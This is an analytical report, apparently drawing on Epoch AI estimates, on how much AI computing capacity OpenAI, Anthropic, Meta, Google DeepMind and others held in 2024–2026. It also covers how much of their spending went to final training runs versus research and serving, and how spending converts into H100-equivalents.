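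Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which Epoch AI assumes 74% was running. Meta Superintelligence Labs shares this capacity mainly with the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 said the recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, while SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the capacity Meta added that year to the laboratory. Epoch AI uses a median of 52% for the laboratory's share, with a range of 33% to 81%, and adds a small amount of rented capacity. Better counts of Google's and Meta's chip purchases would barely narrow the estimate for either company.

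Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small, so Epoch AI allows for a large error. It assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 980 for Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%. Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi, which had an estimated 500,000 to 700,000 H100e for Anthropic, also support a total above 1 million once Anthropic's other rented chips are added.

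The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic cover slightly different things. Both companies' models also run on services that cloud providers sell to their own customers. Anthropic's estimate includes the computing capacity behind those services because Anthropic pays for it. OpenAI doesn't pay for the chips Microsoft uses in this way, so its estimate leaves them out. Counting them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%.

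### Owners and users

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware in these estimates. A TPU that Anthropic rents from Google appears under Google when chips are counted by owner and under Anthropic when they are counted by user, so adding the two kinds of figures can count the same chip twice.

Rental contracts can move a lot of capacity between developers without anyone buying or installing a chip. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in May 2026, it gained about 280,000 H100 equivalents and SpaceXAI lost the same amount. Google, the largest owner of AI chips, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s.

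Cloud companies may also reclaim their chips for their own use. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic has therefore begun to arrange its own data centers, which partners will build and manage and whose computing capacity it will lease. As these open, cloud companies' accounts will give a less complete picture of how much compute Anthropic uses.

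### Most compute lay outside the leading laboratories

If chips took three months to install, the five developers' combined 6.1 million H100e was about 38% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. A six-month delay would reduce the worldwide total to 12 million H100e and also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, making the share about 47%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) likewise concludes that the five probably used less than half.

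Nobody has a full account of the rest. Epoch AI suggests that some of it likely goes to smaller developers of language models, companies that serve openly available models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own large models, which the estimate leaves out.

The leading laboratories' share seems to be rising. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2024 add up to about 1.5 million H100e, or 22% of the chips sold by then, compared with 30% a year later. But the 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta are even rougher than those for 2025. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI, whose capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled.

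Money is the main reason to expect this to continue. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year. In May, Epoch AI inferred from outside forecasts of the two companies' electrical power that their compute capacity would again grow about fourfold in 2026. They would then have about 12 million H100e at the end of the year. That would be 22% of the 54 million that chipmakers will have sold by then if sales grow 2.5-fold, up from 15% a year earlier.

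An AI company's computing capacity can grow faster than the industry's only until the company has most of the available chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies together start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

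The shift could also stop much earlier. Long-term contracts already cover much of the remaining capacity, and demand for openly available models such as DeepSeek's may be growing quickly too.

### Experiments, final runs and serving

The most detailed breakdown of a leading developer's compute is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors that September, so its figures for the last quarter are projections. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. It also booked $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research compute $2 billion. Training and research together come to $5 billion, about three quarters of the total.

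Final training runs for released models accounted for only about $480 million of that $5 billion. Most of this was probably for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With values near the middle of each range, the cost is

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Combining the low ends of the ranges gives $130 million for final runs. Combining the high ends gives $1.2 billion, which is still only about a quarter of the $5 billion. The assumption about research costs matters less. If OpenAI's research compute had cost $1 billion instead of $2 billion, the share for final runs would be 12%, and if it had cost $3 billion, the share would be 8%.

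The $3 billion that OpenAI labelled as training was therefore about six times the cost of the final runs. It presumably included many trial runs and unreleased models, but outsiders don't know how OpenAI separated training from research.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) has since compared the cost of final training runs with research spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The paper took research spending from documents the companies published before selling shares in Hong Kong. It estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training FLOP, an assumed utilization and a price per chip-hour.

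| Company | Period of spending | Research and training compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A company that follows the leaders can copy what already works, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share for final runs falls to about 12%. This is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not subtract the research behind those models.

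These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations. Engineers keep chips busy during a final run, while experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If final runs at OpenAI reached 35% utilization and all other research 20%, the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would have bought about 16% of the operations.

While it is underway, a training run can also occupy a larger share of a company's hardware than annual averages indicate. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily during 2024, it had about 200,000 H100e by midyear. Training GPT-4.5 would then have used 20% to 50% of that capacity for several months.

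In 2025 OpenAI spent about $8 billion of its $16.3 billion compute bill on research and training, and about as much on serving. Research and training costs had risen about 1.6-fold in a year, while serving costs had risen more than fourfold. Applying each year's spending split to year-end capacity estimates based on power suggests that research and training capacity tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's total capacity grew 4.5-fold. Anthropic still spent more on research ($4.1 billion) than on serving ($2.7 billion), according to Epoch AI.

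No comparable split is available for 2026. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, points out that Anthropic's reported expense for compute and infrastructure combines serving with other uses.

### How far spending can stand in for compute

Spending is often the only figure available, and converting it into computing capacity takes one formula:

H100e in use = annual spending rate / (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

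Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2024 from its spending on compute. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, so it was probably spending about $3.6 billion a year when 2024 ended. At $1.95 per H100-equivalent (H100e) hour, that pays for 209,000 H100e. The 90% interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000 because the spending rate and the price are both uncertain.

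Prices vary far more between buyers than within this estimate. The last row of the next table assumes Google is renting Blackwell chips.

| User and period | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|
| DeepMind, mostly on Google's own TPUs, 2025 | Probably under $1 |
| Meta, long cloud contracts, 2025 | $1.20–1.50 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $1.50–2.50 |
| Google, renting from SpaceX, from October 2026 | About $4.50 |

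Comparing two developers' spending can give a misleading ratio of their compute, because a billion dollars a year pays for 114,000 H100e at $1 an hour each but only 25,000 at $4.50. In 2025 Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI, but by OpenAI's own estimate it had about 74% as much power at the end of the year. Anthropic may have paid less per chip, since it uses many Amazon and Google chips, or it may have added most of its capacity late in the year. Differences in the two companies' accounting could also explain part of the gap.

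Anthropic's latest results show that prices can also distort apparent growth over time. The company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The exact quarterly figure was $9.863 billion, up from $5.6 billion in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter total paid for compute under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

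If all of Anthropic's third-quarter spending had bought compute at $1.50 per H100e-hour, the company would have had about 3 million H100e. At $4.50, it would have had 1 million. If the short-term compute, which took half the budget, cost $4.50 and the rest cost $1.50, the total would be about 2 million, a quarter of it short-term. These prices come from other companies' contracts, and Anthropic has not published its own.

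Future commitments are an even weaker guide. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, but they run for up to two decades and include capacity that doesn't exist yet.

Converting money into FLOP requires further assumptions about which chips a company used and at what utilization. Whitfill and colleagues converted OpenAI's research and training spending from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings for the early years. They acknowledge that the conversion involves guesswork. In one check, they assume that training accounts for a tenth of research compute. That figure comes from Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, so it isn't independent evidence that final runs take so small a share.
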